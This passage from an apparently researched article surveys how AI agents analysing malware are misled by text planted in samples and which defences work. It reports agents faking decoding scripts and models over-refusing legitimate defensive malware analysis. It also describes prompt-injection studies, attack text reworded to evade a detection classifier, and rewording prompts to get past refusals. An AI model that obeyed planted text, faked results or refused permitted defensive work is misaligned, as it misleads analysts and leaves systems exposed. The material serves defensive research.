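The models proposed the planted unsafe action in 35 of the 40 adversarial cases and in none of the 40 clean ones, a difference of 87.5 percentage points (interval 75 to 97.5). A repeat on four programs chosen in advance found the same difference.

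This is far more than 3.9 points, but the two studies measured different things. The exploratory study averaged over four models, three tasks and all three failures, and many of its questions gave the target little chance to appear in the answer. The held-out figure covers only authority confusion, in a prompt and answer format designed to detect it. This failure can be nearly reliable under conditions that favour it, but the figure is a poor estimate of how often planted text works in general. The models also only proposed the action, and no tool carried it out.

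A further experiment with the same two models and 16 more programs tested evidence confusion. The models wrote reports from the output of the analysis tools Ghidra, r2pipe and angr. A simple check then accepted any claim supported by enough suitable records, whether or not the records came from the same place. When a report combined all three tools' views of misleading content, the check accepted the false claim in 32 of 32 cases, compared with 6 of 32 for the clean programs and 4 of 32 for the controls. When a report used only one tool, the check accepted the false claim in none of 48 cases. Combining tools, which analysts do partly to catch one tool's mistakes, here made a false claim look confirmed.

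In 8 of 16 cases, the model requested to save an unproven guess as an established fact. But when it later retrieved a saved guess and had no new evidence, it never requested to upgrade the guess to a fact.

All these programs are synthetic, and none contains working malware. The tasks have fixed answer formats and last two turns at most, so they don't test open-ended agents. An agent with dozens of turns could check a suspicious note against the code, but it would also read more of the attacker's text and have more opportunities to act on it.

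### Why did Elastic get the opposite result?

In some of its tests on Claude Opus 4.6, Elastic Security Labs hid text in the program to make the model stop early or reach a wrong conclusion, but none of the attempts worked. The text in the Skynet prototype also failed on both models that Check Point Research tried. In *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (Crawford, Phillips and McClure, 2026), however, text compiled into four small programs misled a decompiler-based agent running on two open-weight models.

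Elastic doesn't report how many attempts it made. Even ten failures in ten independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, so the result doesn't show that Opus 4.6 is immune. Ten straight failures would still be hard to reconcile with a success rate like 35 out of 40, unless the tests differed in some way.

The most obvious difference is the model. Elastic tested only Opus 4.6, which was not among Santos-Grueiro's four models. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung et al., 2026) shows how much the choice of model can matter. The study took 35 real Windows malware samples that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly called malicious and added a false account of each program's purpose, presenting it as a legitimate security product without changing its behaviour. Three models then received a summary of each altered file and gave a verdict in a single call.

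| Verdict on the altered malware (Choi and colleagues) | Harmless | Suspicious or unknown | Malicious |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

The middle column may overstate the effect on GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, because the researchers selected the samples based on Gemini's original verdicts. GPT-5.5 Pro rated nine of the study's programs "suspicious" both with and without the false account, so some of its 25 verdicts may not be downgrades. Gemini's result is much clearer, because none of its 35 verdicts became "harmless" when the researchers instead added commands telling it to change its verdict. The extra text alone therefore can't explain the 30 reversals.

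The false account worked less well on Linux malware. Gemini classified 16 of 40 samples as harmless, and the other two models again classified none as harmless. Choi and colleagues say the rate dropped because the account didn't fit the programs as well. Many of them looked like software for hijacking routers and other small devices.

Averages over several models can hide such differences. In *MARS*, Choi (2026) altered the evidence given to three other models for 182 files, half of them malicious. The models either gave a verdict directly or listed claims about the file, and a fixed formula turned those claims into a verdict. The prompts already told the models not to follow instructions found in the file.

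Adding text that resembled instructions made no clear difference on average in either format. But when Gemini 2.5 Flash listed claims, it stopped flagging 28 of the 44 malicious files it had flagged without the added text. Gemma 4 31B stopped flagging 5 of 75, and GLM-5.2 none of 64. Some of these losses may be due to chance, because Gemini's alerts also varied between runs on identical evidence. Since the average hardly changed, the models must also have flagged almost as many malicious files that they had missed before, perhaps because the added text looked suspicious.

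Removing evidence reduced detection more than adding harmless-looking material did. Removing the fields that listed suspicious indicators cut the share of malware flagged by 10.0 points with direct verdicts and by 29.2 points with claims. Adding harmless-looking material cut it by 4.4 points with direct verdicts and made no clear difference with claims. Choi changed the extracted evidence, not the files themselves, so an attacker might not be able to produce all of these changes.

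### Interface and task

The way text reaches the model could also explain part of the disagreement. Santos-Grueiro tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the models that had proposed the unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases, in a two-turn tool loop with 16 new programs. The misleading text reached them in all 32 sessions, but they never proposed the planted action.

In the tool loop, the program's text arrived in labelled records instead of a mixed prompt. The labels probably account for part of the drop, since presenting the text purely as data had reduced unsafe proposals in the held-out test from 35 to 15. The experiment can't show whether the tool loop, the task or the programs caused the remaining drop, from 15 of 40 to 0 of 32, because all three changed at once. Elastic's agent also worked in a tool loop, and its runs were much longer.

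The tasks also differed. Elastic asked for an exact password, so a model that obeyed a command to stop would have had nothing to report, and a wrong password could be checked against the recovered algorithm. The held-out test looked at which action the model proposed, which a planted instruction can supply directly. Malware triage is more like the held-out test, because a false account of the program's purpose can supply the whole verdict.

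Opus 4.6 resisted Elastic's planted instructions, but Elastic did mislead it with a program that did an ordinary job in plain view and concealed its real purpose. Without a hint, the model reported only the ordinary job. When told that something was hidden, it noticed an oddity but dismissed it. In Quarkslab's trial with Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, a file name and some alarming-looking code also led whole analyses astray, though Quarkslab had no clean versions for comparison.

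The text in the held-out test contained an instruction and worked on two models, so the results don't simply show that commands fail and false descriptions succeed. Talos's best techniques succeeded about 35% of the time, which is between the two extremes.

A case study of Opus 4.6 shows that task wording can matter even when the model and the misleading content stay the same. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gave the model two obfuscated JavaScript programs whose encoded names were wrong, such as "attraction" for a force that pushes objects apart. In early tests, the model had recognised misleading comments as irrelevant or as prompt injection. But when asked to deobfuscate the programs, it kept wrong names in all 13 standard runs. In most of the runs checked for this, it also wrote comments beside the wrong name that correctly described the operation.

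Telling the model to verify the names didn't help. The wrong names survived in all nine runs, including three in which the prompt warned that the names might be adversarial. When the prompt asked for a fresh implementation instead, a given wrong name appeared in at most one of five runs for one program and in none of five for the other. The study is small, and its only author designed the tests and scored the comments knowing which names were wrong. But whether a name appears in the code is easier to score objectively, and the drop from every run to almost none is too large to dismiss as noise.

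The prompt's wording also affected refusals. On one of these programs, which contained no malware, the model refused in none of five runs with the standard request but in all five when the prompt presented the same code as a security task.

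## Can a pipeline stop a sample's text from acting as an instruction or as proof?

Careful prompt wording can change how a model treats misleading text, but it can't guarantee that the model will ignore it. Defenders can also put ordinary software between the sample and the model. Some of this software removes suspicious text before the model reads it, while other designs limit what the text can do if it gets through.

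### Filters

Crawford and McClure (2026), in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested two filters on an agent that reads programs through the decompiler Ghidra. Both filters examine the tool output before it reaches the agent's model. One searches for a fixed pattern of characters that the planted text contained. The other is a small neural-network classifier that the researchers trained on harmless and malicious tool output.

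The classifier flagged all 20 of the study's attack programs when it read their extracted strings, but it flagged only 15 of the 24 decompiled functions that contained planted text. A pipeline can't rely on the strings alone, because a list of strings can omit text that the decompiler displays.

A small change to the formatting of the planted text made the fixed-pattern search miss all 20 programs. The altered text still misled the agent in 8 of them when the agent ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and in 10 when it ran on the larger GPT-OSS 120B. The classifier again flagged all 20 from their strings.

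The researchers then adapted the text to evade the classifier. With the classifier checking decompiled code, 13 of 20 adapted attacks got past it and misled the agent. The researchers had full access to the classifier and the agent's model, which a malware author attacking a commercial product usually lacks. The result is therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast, but it shows that a classifier can detect every known example and still miss text written to evade it.

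False alarms could be a bigger problem in daily use. The published rates for a separate test set are consistent with 41 texts, five of them malicious. The classifier found all five and raised one false alarm, but the set is too small to estimate the false alarm rate in practice. At VirusTotal's volume, a rate of 1% would flag about 20,000 harmless files a day, and almost every alarm would be false because text aimed at models is still so rare.

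This kind of filter also can't catch misleading strings that aren't addressed to a model, such as "credential_dump_enabled". To keep a model from treating such a string as proof, the pipeline has to control which claims the string can count as evidence for.

### Rules outside the model

Santos-Grueiro designed RARE-Guard, a set of controls that limits how the sample's content can be used instead of trying to recognise suspicious text. Any of that content may guide the analysis, but it can't act as an instruction, and it counts as evidence only for what it can show. Ordinary software outside the model enforces these rules.

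This software gives every item of tool output an identifier and keeps a table that the model can't see or change. The table records which tool produced the item, who controls its contents, where in the binary it came from and what kind of evidence it provides. The model reads a short version of each item and has to cite identifiers when it makes a claim or requests an action. If the model cites an identifier that doesn't exist, the software treats the claim as unsupported.

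*Data-only display* labels everything from the sample as data and keeps it apart from the analyst's instructions. It cut unsafe proposals from 35 to 15 of 40 in the held-out test of RARE-Bench. A warning in the prompt can have a similar effect. When Choi and colleagues told the model to treat a sample's claims about itself as unverified, the number of malware samples it called harmless fell from 29 to 15 of 35. Both measures roughly halved the failures, but neither is enough on its own.

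With *tool authorization*, software makes the final decision about actions instead of the model. The model can only submit a request that names a tool, its arguments, the purpose and the supporting records. The software checks the request against a list of allowed tools, the permissions the analyst has granted and resource limits. For example, it denies requests for unrestricted shell commands and for network destinations that the attacker chose. In the held-out test, it denied all 15 remaining unsafe proposals and approved all 40 matching requests from the analyst.

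The sample's text had still influenced the model in those 15 cases. Authorization can only deny an action that the model requests, so it doesn't help when fake error messages like those in macOS.Gaslight cause an agent to stop early, or when a refusal trigger makes it decline the file.

Approving the right actions doesn't ensure a good analysis. Only 8 of the 40 approved requests led to a successful result. In the two-turn tool loop, the software approved and ran all 32 of the analyst's requests, but only 6 sessions ended with a correct report, compared with 31 of 32 on clean programs. The models never proposed the planted action in this loop, so the 15 denials are the only evidence of how authorization performs against an attack.

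### Three tools, one string

Santos-Grueiro's next two controls concern proof. The *Support Gate* checks whether the cited records are the right kind of evidence for the claim. A string shows only that the file contains certain text. A claim that the program can do something needs reachable code that does it, and a claim that the program did something needs a record from a run. If the evidence falls short, the gate keeps the observation but marks the claim as a hypothesis or insufficiently supported.

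The Support Gate counts suitable records without checking whether they repeat each other. The *Provenance Gate* adds this check. Suppose the analysis tools Ghidra, r2pipe and angr all display "credential_dump_enabled", and the model cites the three records as proof that the program steals credentials. Suppose also that the records pass the evidence-type check and that the claim needs at least two of them.

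1. The Support Gate counts three records and validates the claim.
2. The Provenance Gate looks up the three identifiers in the hidden table, which lists the same location in the binary for all of them.
3. It counts them as one source and applies the same rule again. One is fewer than two, so the claim is now insufficiently supported.

A record of the program reading stored passwords during a run would have a different origin, so it would count separately.

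In the held-out test, the Support Gate validated 23 of 40 false claims that rested on repeated records, while the Provenance Gate validated none of them. Both gates accepted all 40 properly supported claims. To check that the grouping caused the difference, Santos-Grueiro gave every record a different made-up origin and ran the Provenance Gate again. Its decisions then matched the Support Gate's in all 384 cases.

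The next study used real output from the three tools. In half of its programs, the misleading records came from one location. In the other half, they came from different locations, but the table showed that earlier processing had derived them all from the same item. When the gate grouped records by location alone, it still validated all 16 false claims in the second half, so it also had to trace the records back to a common ancestor.

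| Claims in reports that combined three tools (Santos-Grueiro) | Validated by the Support Gate | Validated with the right grouping |
|---|---:|---:|
| False, records from one location | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| False, records with a common ancestor | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| False, clean program | 6 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| False, program with harmless additions | 4 of 32 | 4 of 32 |
| Properly supported | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

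Grouping did not stop the ten false claims in the third and fourth rows. The gate's rule implies that these claims had enough records with separate origins. A model can misread several pieces of evidence, and checking their provenance can't reveal that.

Using only one tool would also avoid false corroboration, but it can miss true findings. Reports based on Ghidra alone supported all 16 true claims tested, while those based on r2pipe alone supported 9 and those based on angr alone supported 5. Combining tools is therefore worthwhile if the pipeline tracks which records belong together.

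The pipeline has to keep track of each record's source from the start. If it merges the tools' output into plain text, later software can't reliably work out which records share a source. Even with complete records, identical text at two places in a file may count as two sources. Santos-Grueiro stresses that separate origins don't prove independence. With malware, one author may have written everything in the file.

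### Memory and the final report

The *State Gate* controls what the agent saves for later. It stores each statement with its status, its sources and a mark showing that it came from the sample. A saved guess can become an established fact only if it passes the claim checks again with new evidence.

The models asked to save eight guesses as facts, but the earlier checks downgraded them. All 16 statements in the test therefore went into memory as guesses and were still marked as guesses when the models retrieved them. The models never asked to upgrade one without new evidence, so the State Gate never had to deny an upgrade, and its effect on this failure is unknown.

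When new evidence arrived, the models' claims passed in 11 of 16 cases when the status and sources were preserved, and in 8 of 16 when the notes were stored as plain text. This difference could easily be due to chance.

The last control was needed because a rejected claim could still reach the analyst through the free-text answer in the model's draft. The gates act only on structured claims, and in all 32 cases with repeated evidence, the free-text answer also stated the false claim. Santos-Grueiro therefore added software that writes the report only from claims the gates have processed, each with the status it received. All 864 resulting reports matched the gates' decisions. A pipeline that checks the claims but shows the analyst the model's own summary would lose much of the benefit.

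RARE-Guard prevents particular errors but doesn't make the model much better at analysis. Across 320 held-out cases, provenance grouping raised the share of answers that were both correct and safe from 40.6% to 47.8%. The Support Gate's own contribution is unclear because, when only text could support a claim, the models' drafts never affirmed the false claim, so the gate had nothing to reject.

RARE-Bench's synthetic programs and short tasks limit these results too, and Santos-Grueiro did not test the gates against text written to get past them. An attacker who knew that repeated strings no longer count would presumably try to supply stronger-looking evidence.

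Leaving the verdict to fixed rules can reduce accuracy. In Choi's main test, on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, all six models were 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points more accurate when they gave the verdict directly than when a formula calculated it from claims. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the formula flagged 57.7% of the Windows malware, compared with 99.3% for direct verdicts, but it raised fewer false alarms.

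Choi's formula added up the category and severity of each claim without checking the evidence, so this was not a test of RARE-Guard, but it does show that a list of claims can lose information a model uses in its verdict. RARE-Guard's tests measured decisions about individual claims, so they can't show how the gates would affect the accuracy of malware verdicts.

### CaMeL and the cost of planning ahead

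Prompt injection also threatens agents that handle email, files and payments, and researchers have developed more general defences for them. One of the most widely tested is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. Like RARE-Guard, it relies on software outside the model, but it also keeps all untrusted data from the model that plans the work.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with the example of a user who asks an agent to find meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. A planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions, but not the notes. It writes a short Python program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the result. A second, quarantined model writes the summary and can't call any tools.

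An interpreter runs the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), it labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks the labels against security policies at each tool call. An instruction hidden in the notes reaches only the quarantined model. It may affect which of the planned branches the program takes, but it can't add a step that the planning model didn't write.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compared CaMeL with other designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. The comparison used 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small.

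| Defence (Xu and colleagues) | Successful attacks (of 13,935) | Tasks completed when not attacked | Tokens per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 35.7% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped more than 99% of the attacks that succeeded without a defence, but it also cut the share of completed tasks by more than half. Many small models couldn't write a program that ran, and one produced no usable program in 68% of its runs.

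In Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the agent's model writes the permissions, plan or constraints that the software enforces, so a mistake by the model can authorize an attack. Xu and colleagues designed CapLite, which derives its rules from the tool descriptions and allows an action such as a payment only if details like the recipient and the amount appear in the user's request. The comparison supports RARE-Guard's approach of not letting the model set authorization rules.

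CaMeL reduces task success less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without security policies, so this loss came from separating planning from data.

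The strongest models may also gain less from CaMeL. In a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, but two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounted for most of the 12.9%. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might.

All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL crossed from one agent to another. The first agent handled the planted text as data, but put it in a message that the second agent read as its user's instructions. Passing data from tools through a separate channel stopped these attacks. A malware pipeline needs the same precaution if one agent examines the file and another acts on the first agent's notes.

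CaMeL can also be slow. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports delays roughly 10 to 100 times as long as without a defence. In *ActGuard* (2026), CaMeL took about 212 seconds per task with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. No attack succeeded in that test, but the perfect security score means little because the agent also completed none of its tasks while under attack.

A filter can sometimes offer the better trade-off between security and task completion. On one set of cases in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 7.5% with a filter called PromptArmor and 2.5% with CaMeL. The agent completed 90% of its tasks with the filter but only 27.5% with CaMeL. The percentages would fit a test of 40 cases, in which the two defences would differ by only two successful attacks. A filter could also perform considerably worse if attackers adapted to it, as happened in Crawford and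 McClure's study.

### Would CaMeL suit an analysis agent?

CaMeL's failures on AgentDojo and AssetOpsBench suggest that it would be poorly suited to in-depth analysis, although neither benchmark includes reverse engineering. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of the failed tasks to the plan, which the model had to write before it saw any data. Sometimes a tool's result showed that another step was needed, but the plan didn't include it.

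A reverse engineer usually chooses the next function after reading the last one, and may discover only halfway through that the program is packed or that it decrypts a web address while running. CaMeL's plan, written in advance, would have to anticipate all of this. CaMeL would fit triage with fixed steps better, such as extracting a summary from each file and asking a model to judge it.

Many analysis agents can also run shell commands, which makes it harder to separate planning from data. In *INFUSE* (2026), a defence modelled on CaMeL and adapted to agents with shell access did not clearly reduce attack success. This result may not hold for a full implementation of CaMeL.

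Even where CaMeL works well, it protects actions better than conclusions. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that an attacker who can't change the plan may still influence what the quarantined model writes. In malware triage, that output could be the verdict, so the program could follow its plan exactly, send no data to an unauthorized recipient and still record the malware as harmless.

In CapLite's security figures, Xu and colleagues excluded 20 of AgentDojo's 949 attack cases from the success rate because the attacker wanted only a certain sentence in the agent's final answer, which CapLite doesn't try to prevent. A malware author who wants a clean verdict has much the same goal. RARE-Guard's claim checks address false conclusions, but only when the software can tell from the records that the evidence is too weak or comes from a single source.

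## What else makes an agent's verdict dependable?

An agent that is limited in how it can use a sample's text can still misread code that isn't deceptive, skip the function that matters or stop halfway. Researchers have tested some remedies for these failures, but several of the most common recommendations are still untested.

### A correct answer is not enough

Suppose a program stores the text "KHOOR" and turns it into "HELLO" by moving each letter back three places in the alphabet. An agent has to recover the word and supply a script that decodes it. One script reads the stored letters and shifts them. Another just prints "HELLO", which the agent found in an old note. Both print the right word, so the output doesn't show whether the agent worked out the decoding.

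Changing the input shows whether a script decodes it or just prints a fixed answer. Given "ZRUOG", the first script prints "WORLD", while the second still prints "HELLO". The person checking needs a correct answer from a source other than the agent, such as the program's own decoding routine run in an emulator. Rerunning the script in a clean environment would catch one that reads the answer from a leftover file, but not one that always prints "HELLO".

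Quarkslab's trial produced fabricated scripts of this kind. These two checks are only recommendations so far, and published measurements of how many fabrications they catch are hard to find.

Solving a puzzle is similarly ambiguous evidence that an agent is dependable. Benkraouda and colleagues found that agents mapped the program's structure in only 6% of successful runs on the easier picoCTF puzzles. But many of those puzzles come with source code, so skipping that step was often reasonable.

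### Testing a claim by running the program

In *LUMEN*, Valakuzhy, Yong Wong and colleagues tested checks against observed behaviour on real malware. They chose samples from 22 families whose known malicious behaviour did not appear in CAPE, a widely used sandbox. A model had to find the instruction that determines whether each program hides that behaviour. The right instruction must be a branch that ran in the sandbox, so ordinary software can reject many wrong answers by checking them against the disassembly and the record of the run.

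LUMEN then identifies the conditions the program was waiting for, such as certain command-line arguments, and runs it again under those conditions. In 68% of the samples, this exposed severe malicious behaviour where CAPE had found none. On one sample, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 83 answers without LUMEN, all wrong, and cost more than $8. With LUMEN, it gave one answer, which was correct, for just under $0.20.

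LUMEN also selects and combines the material the model reads, so the checks don't account for the whole improvement. The program may still be malicious even if a second run exposes nothing new.

*A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) describes a similar division of work. When a sample's run ends early, a model reads the record of that run and proposes rules for bypassing the sample's evasion check. The sandbox then tests the rules by running the sample.

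Many agents can't check their claims this way. In their April 2026 review, Radey and colleagues found that most agents use static analysis and have particular trouble with obfuscation and large programs. The review cites a 2024 study in which control-flow flattening and bogus control flow each cut the success of a decompilation model by more than 70%.

The rest are hybrids, which read the code and run it. In some, the model proposes commands and a person executes them, which is safer but slow, while in others the agent executes them itself. Radey and colleagues recommend cross-checks between static and dynamic findings, voting among agents, and tools that control the clock a program reads, but their review doesn't test any of these.

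### Tying each finding to code

A claim is easier to check if it comes with the address of the relevant code or the record of an event. In SentinelOne's *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine*, every capability in the final report needs an address and an excerpt of decompiled code. Four agents, each using a different reverse-engineering tool, confirm or reject one another's claims before the final report. They corrected a server address in which a tool had replaced a slash with an underscore, and rejected a supposed Tor address that was really standard text from the Go programming language. These are selected examples, and SentinelOne doesn't report an error rate.

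*Malaika* (Qian, Zheng et al., 2026) measures what happens when parts of such a system are missing. In its system for analyzing Android apps, one agent looks for malicious behaviour, starting from functions that static analysis flagged, and another reviews the evidence. The researchers compared the behaviours reported for 20 malicious apps with the techniques that MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists for the same malware families.

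| System (Qian and colleagues, average of three runs) | Techniques listed for the family | Techniques not listed | Cost per app |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full Malaika | 75 | 37 | $0.33 |
| Without static-analysis tools | 42 | 121 | $0.12 |
| Without catalogue search | 45 | 97 | $0.19 |
| Without the reviewer | 78 | 40 | $0.17 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 159 | 110 | $1.54 |

Without the tools that locate relevant code, the number of unlisted techniques more than tripled. The reviewer removed only about three listed and three unlisted techniques, which is within the variation between runs, and nearly doubled the cost. Qian and colleagues describe it as a conservative filter, but these figures are weak evidence that it is worth the cost.

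The comparison is limited because an app may use a technique that the catalogue doesn't list for its family, so some "unlisted" findings may be correct. Malaika also stops once the reviewer has accepted five malicious findings, which saves money but may leave out behaviour that matters to the victim. Claude Code found more than twice as many listed techniques as Malaika, and three times as many unlisted ones.

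### Isolating the agent

An agent that runs a sample or its own scripts needs an environment where mistakes do little harm. A fresh workspace for every sample keeps old reports and answer keys out of the agent's reach. Passwords and access keys should be kept outside that workspace, in software that performs only approved operations. The machine running the sample should have no route to the internet or the company's network, even if the model itself is online.

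There is good reason to follow these recommendations, although none of the studies here measures how much each one reduces harm. Radey and colleagues describe Mantis, which defends against AI-driven hacking by manipulating the attacker's agent into giving the defender control of the attacker's machine. A hostile sample might do the same to an analyst's agent. ESET says attackers could also hijack an agent's calls to unpackers and deobfuscators to deliver malware.

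Isolation can also fail without a hostile sample, as happened in the Hugging Face incident. Limiting an agent's tools and their running time reduces this risk. *CHASE* (2026), a system for analyzing Python packages, provides fixed decoding tools and runs other code fragments in a sandbox for at most one minute.

### Unfinished is not clean

A pipeline should record a refusal, a timeout or an exhausted budget as "unresolved" and pass the file to another tool or a person. This rule, which follows ESET's advice, is easy to break by accident. In an early version of SentinelOne's system, a script printed "Analysis complete" even when the reverse-engineering tool had failed. The agent then tried to interpret an empty file and produced nonsense. In another run, a timeout silently killed the agent writing the report, and the system restarted it only after a person noticed the report was missing.

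Software that checks only for explicit refusals will miss some refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,390 requests from students defending computers in a competition. The researchers also counted evasive or uselessly general answers as refusals, and they found that models refused 34.3% of malware-analysis requests. The models date from 2024, so the rate is out of date, but a vague answer can still look like a completed analysis. It is safer to accept a verdict only if the required fields are complete and the evidence is attached.

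Rewording the prompt may get a model to complete some analyses it had refused. In the same study, models refused 21.8% of requests in which the student mentioned being authorised or on the defending side, and 13.7% when the researchers removed these statements. A pipeline could therefore try a second wording or model before involving a person.

Time limits need similar care. In Benkraouda and colleagues' tests, 85% of successful runs finished within five minutes, so stopping there would have saved a lot of money and lost few solved puzzles. The same limit would be too short for SRE-Bench, where analyses can take hours.

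The pipeline also needs a way to flag malware without relying on the model. If a signature matches known malware or a sandbox records a file being encrypted for ransom, the alert should stand even if the model refuses the task, misses the evidence or labels the file harmless. This follows from ESET's advice that no single model should have sole authority to declare code safe. CHASE applies the idea on a smaller scale, with a tool that looks up a domain or web address on VirusTotal and handles the long hash values itself because models tend to garble them.

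Defenders can use text or code meant to hinder a model as a signature. SentinelLABS's *The Latest Threat Research and Intelligence* describes an open-source tool built to defeat AI reverse engineering. It slowed the analysis but did not stop it, and its traps can help defenders detect the tool.

Letting the model and the signatures raise alerts separately can increase false alarms. If each flags 2% of 9,900 harmless files, the number of false alarms can rise from 198 to as many as 396.

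### Unpacking the code before the model reads it

Specialised software can remove some protections before the model sees the program. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on JavaScript packages, where attackers can hide a small malicious program in a huge file. One real package contained a list of more than 1.3 million numbers that turned into malicious code at runtime. The 4.5-megabyte file was far too long for many models, and detectors often skip files that large.

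CASHEWS first decodes the file, repeating this step if it reveals another encoded layer. It separates code the developer bundled into the file, removes parts that appear unrelated to sensitive operations such as network access, and shortens very long names and strings. Some decoding requires running a piece of the untrusted program, which CASHEWS does in a sandbox. It also limits time, memory and output so a malicious file can't keep the preprocessor running forever.

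The researchers tested 512 large files, 166 of them malicious. With DeepSeek V4 Flash and a single prompt per file, the results were:

| Input (Noirot Ferrand and colleagues) | Files the model could read | Malware missed (of 166) | False alarms (of 346) | Model cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original file | 69.7% | 57 | 0 | $4.67 |
| Preprocessed file | 78.5% | 40 | 1 | $4.34 |
| Preprocessed; three most suspicious parts if still too long | 100% | 26 | 3 | $9.34 |

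The researchers counted every unread file as harmless because manual review would be impractical at the scale of a public package registry. This breaks the rule about unresolved files. Preprocessing matters because, without it, a team following that rule would have had to send about 155 of the 512 files elsewhere.

Reading a file's three most suspicious parts isn't a complete analysis, however. Some of the remaining misses occurred because the malicious part ranked below third. A pipeline should record which parts the model didn't read, even when the software reports 100% coverage.

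CASHEWS also removes comments, so a refusal trigger in a comment, like the one in the Hades packages, should never reach the model. But preprocessing can also remove evidence, and the researchers acknowledge that shortening text may hide behaviour. Keeping the original file lets an agent or analyst check what was removed.

The evidence is thinner for compiled programs. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested deobfuscation on malware. Two rule-based tools handled unfamiliar variations poorly, while a model trained for the task preserved the code's meaning best, though its output still needs checking against the original. For JavaScript, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) mentions CASCADE, a deobfuscation system that Google uses in production.

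### When a second opinion repeats the first

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two models each miss 20 of 100 malicious files. If their errors are independent, both will miss about four of the same files. If both have trouble with the same protection, they could miss the same 20.

*Automated Malware Family Classification using Weighted Hierarchical Ensembles of Large Language Models* (2026) argues for combining models because a single model's predictions are unstable under obfuscation. Tests with misleading text show that a second model can avoid the first one's mistakes but can also share them. In the study by Choi and colleagues, Gemini called some altered Windows malware harmless, but neither of the other two models did so for any of those samples, so a second model would have prevented all of those mistakes. In RARE-Bench's held-out test, however,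 the same planted text misled models from two developers in most cases.

Repeated attempts by one model can overlap even when the prompts differ, as they did with Benkraouda and colleagues' four prompting strategies.

SentinelOne's four agents use different tools, but all run on Claude models, and each sees the conclusions of those before it. In one test, only the Ghidra agent initially found some encrypted strings, and the others confirmed them after being asked whether it was right. They may have verified the strings properly, but their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate discoveries would be. Giving each agent the raw sample before it sees the others' answers would make their errors less dependent on one another. SentinelOne hasn't published a comparison of the two approaches.

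Agreement between runs is also a poor guide to completeness. Qian and colleagues point out that a system can look stable because it keeps leaving things out. In the Malaika study, Codex with GPT-5.4 wrote the most consistent summaries of any system but found only 56 listed techniques, compared with Claude Code's 159.

### What human review can and can't catch

Human analysts can investigate unresolved files and question a convincing report, but there are too few of them to check everything. Valakuzhy and colleagues cite an earlier study that used extensive automation and 900 hours of manual triage. Its researchers estimated that analyzing the remaining samples would still take 250 full-time analysts a day.

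The small, unprotected programs in the study by Doria and colleagues took people 47 to 75 minutes each. At that speed, 100 files a day would occupy 10 to 16 analysts. Checking a finished report should take less time if every claim points to a piece of code. Five experienced malware analysts interviewed for LUMEN said they would need results they could easily check with tools they already trust.

ESET warns that attackers could cause delays by steering agents towards actions that require human approval. A rule that sends every unresolved file straight to a person would make this attack easier. Trying another tool first and ranking the remaining files by potential harm would save analysts' time, though no published study has tested either measure in this setting.

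Reviewing only alarms also leaves missed malware undiscovered. In the earlier example with 10,000 files and no evasion, the agent clears 9,712 files, 10 of which are malicious. A person who checked 100 of the cleared files at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding a malicious one. Adding known malware to the stream, including packed and obfuscated samples, would reveal misses with far less work. However, it can't show how the agent handles techniques nobody has seen.
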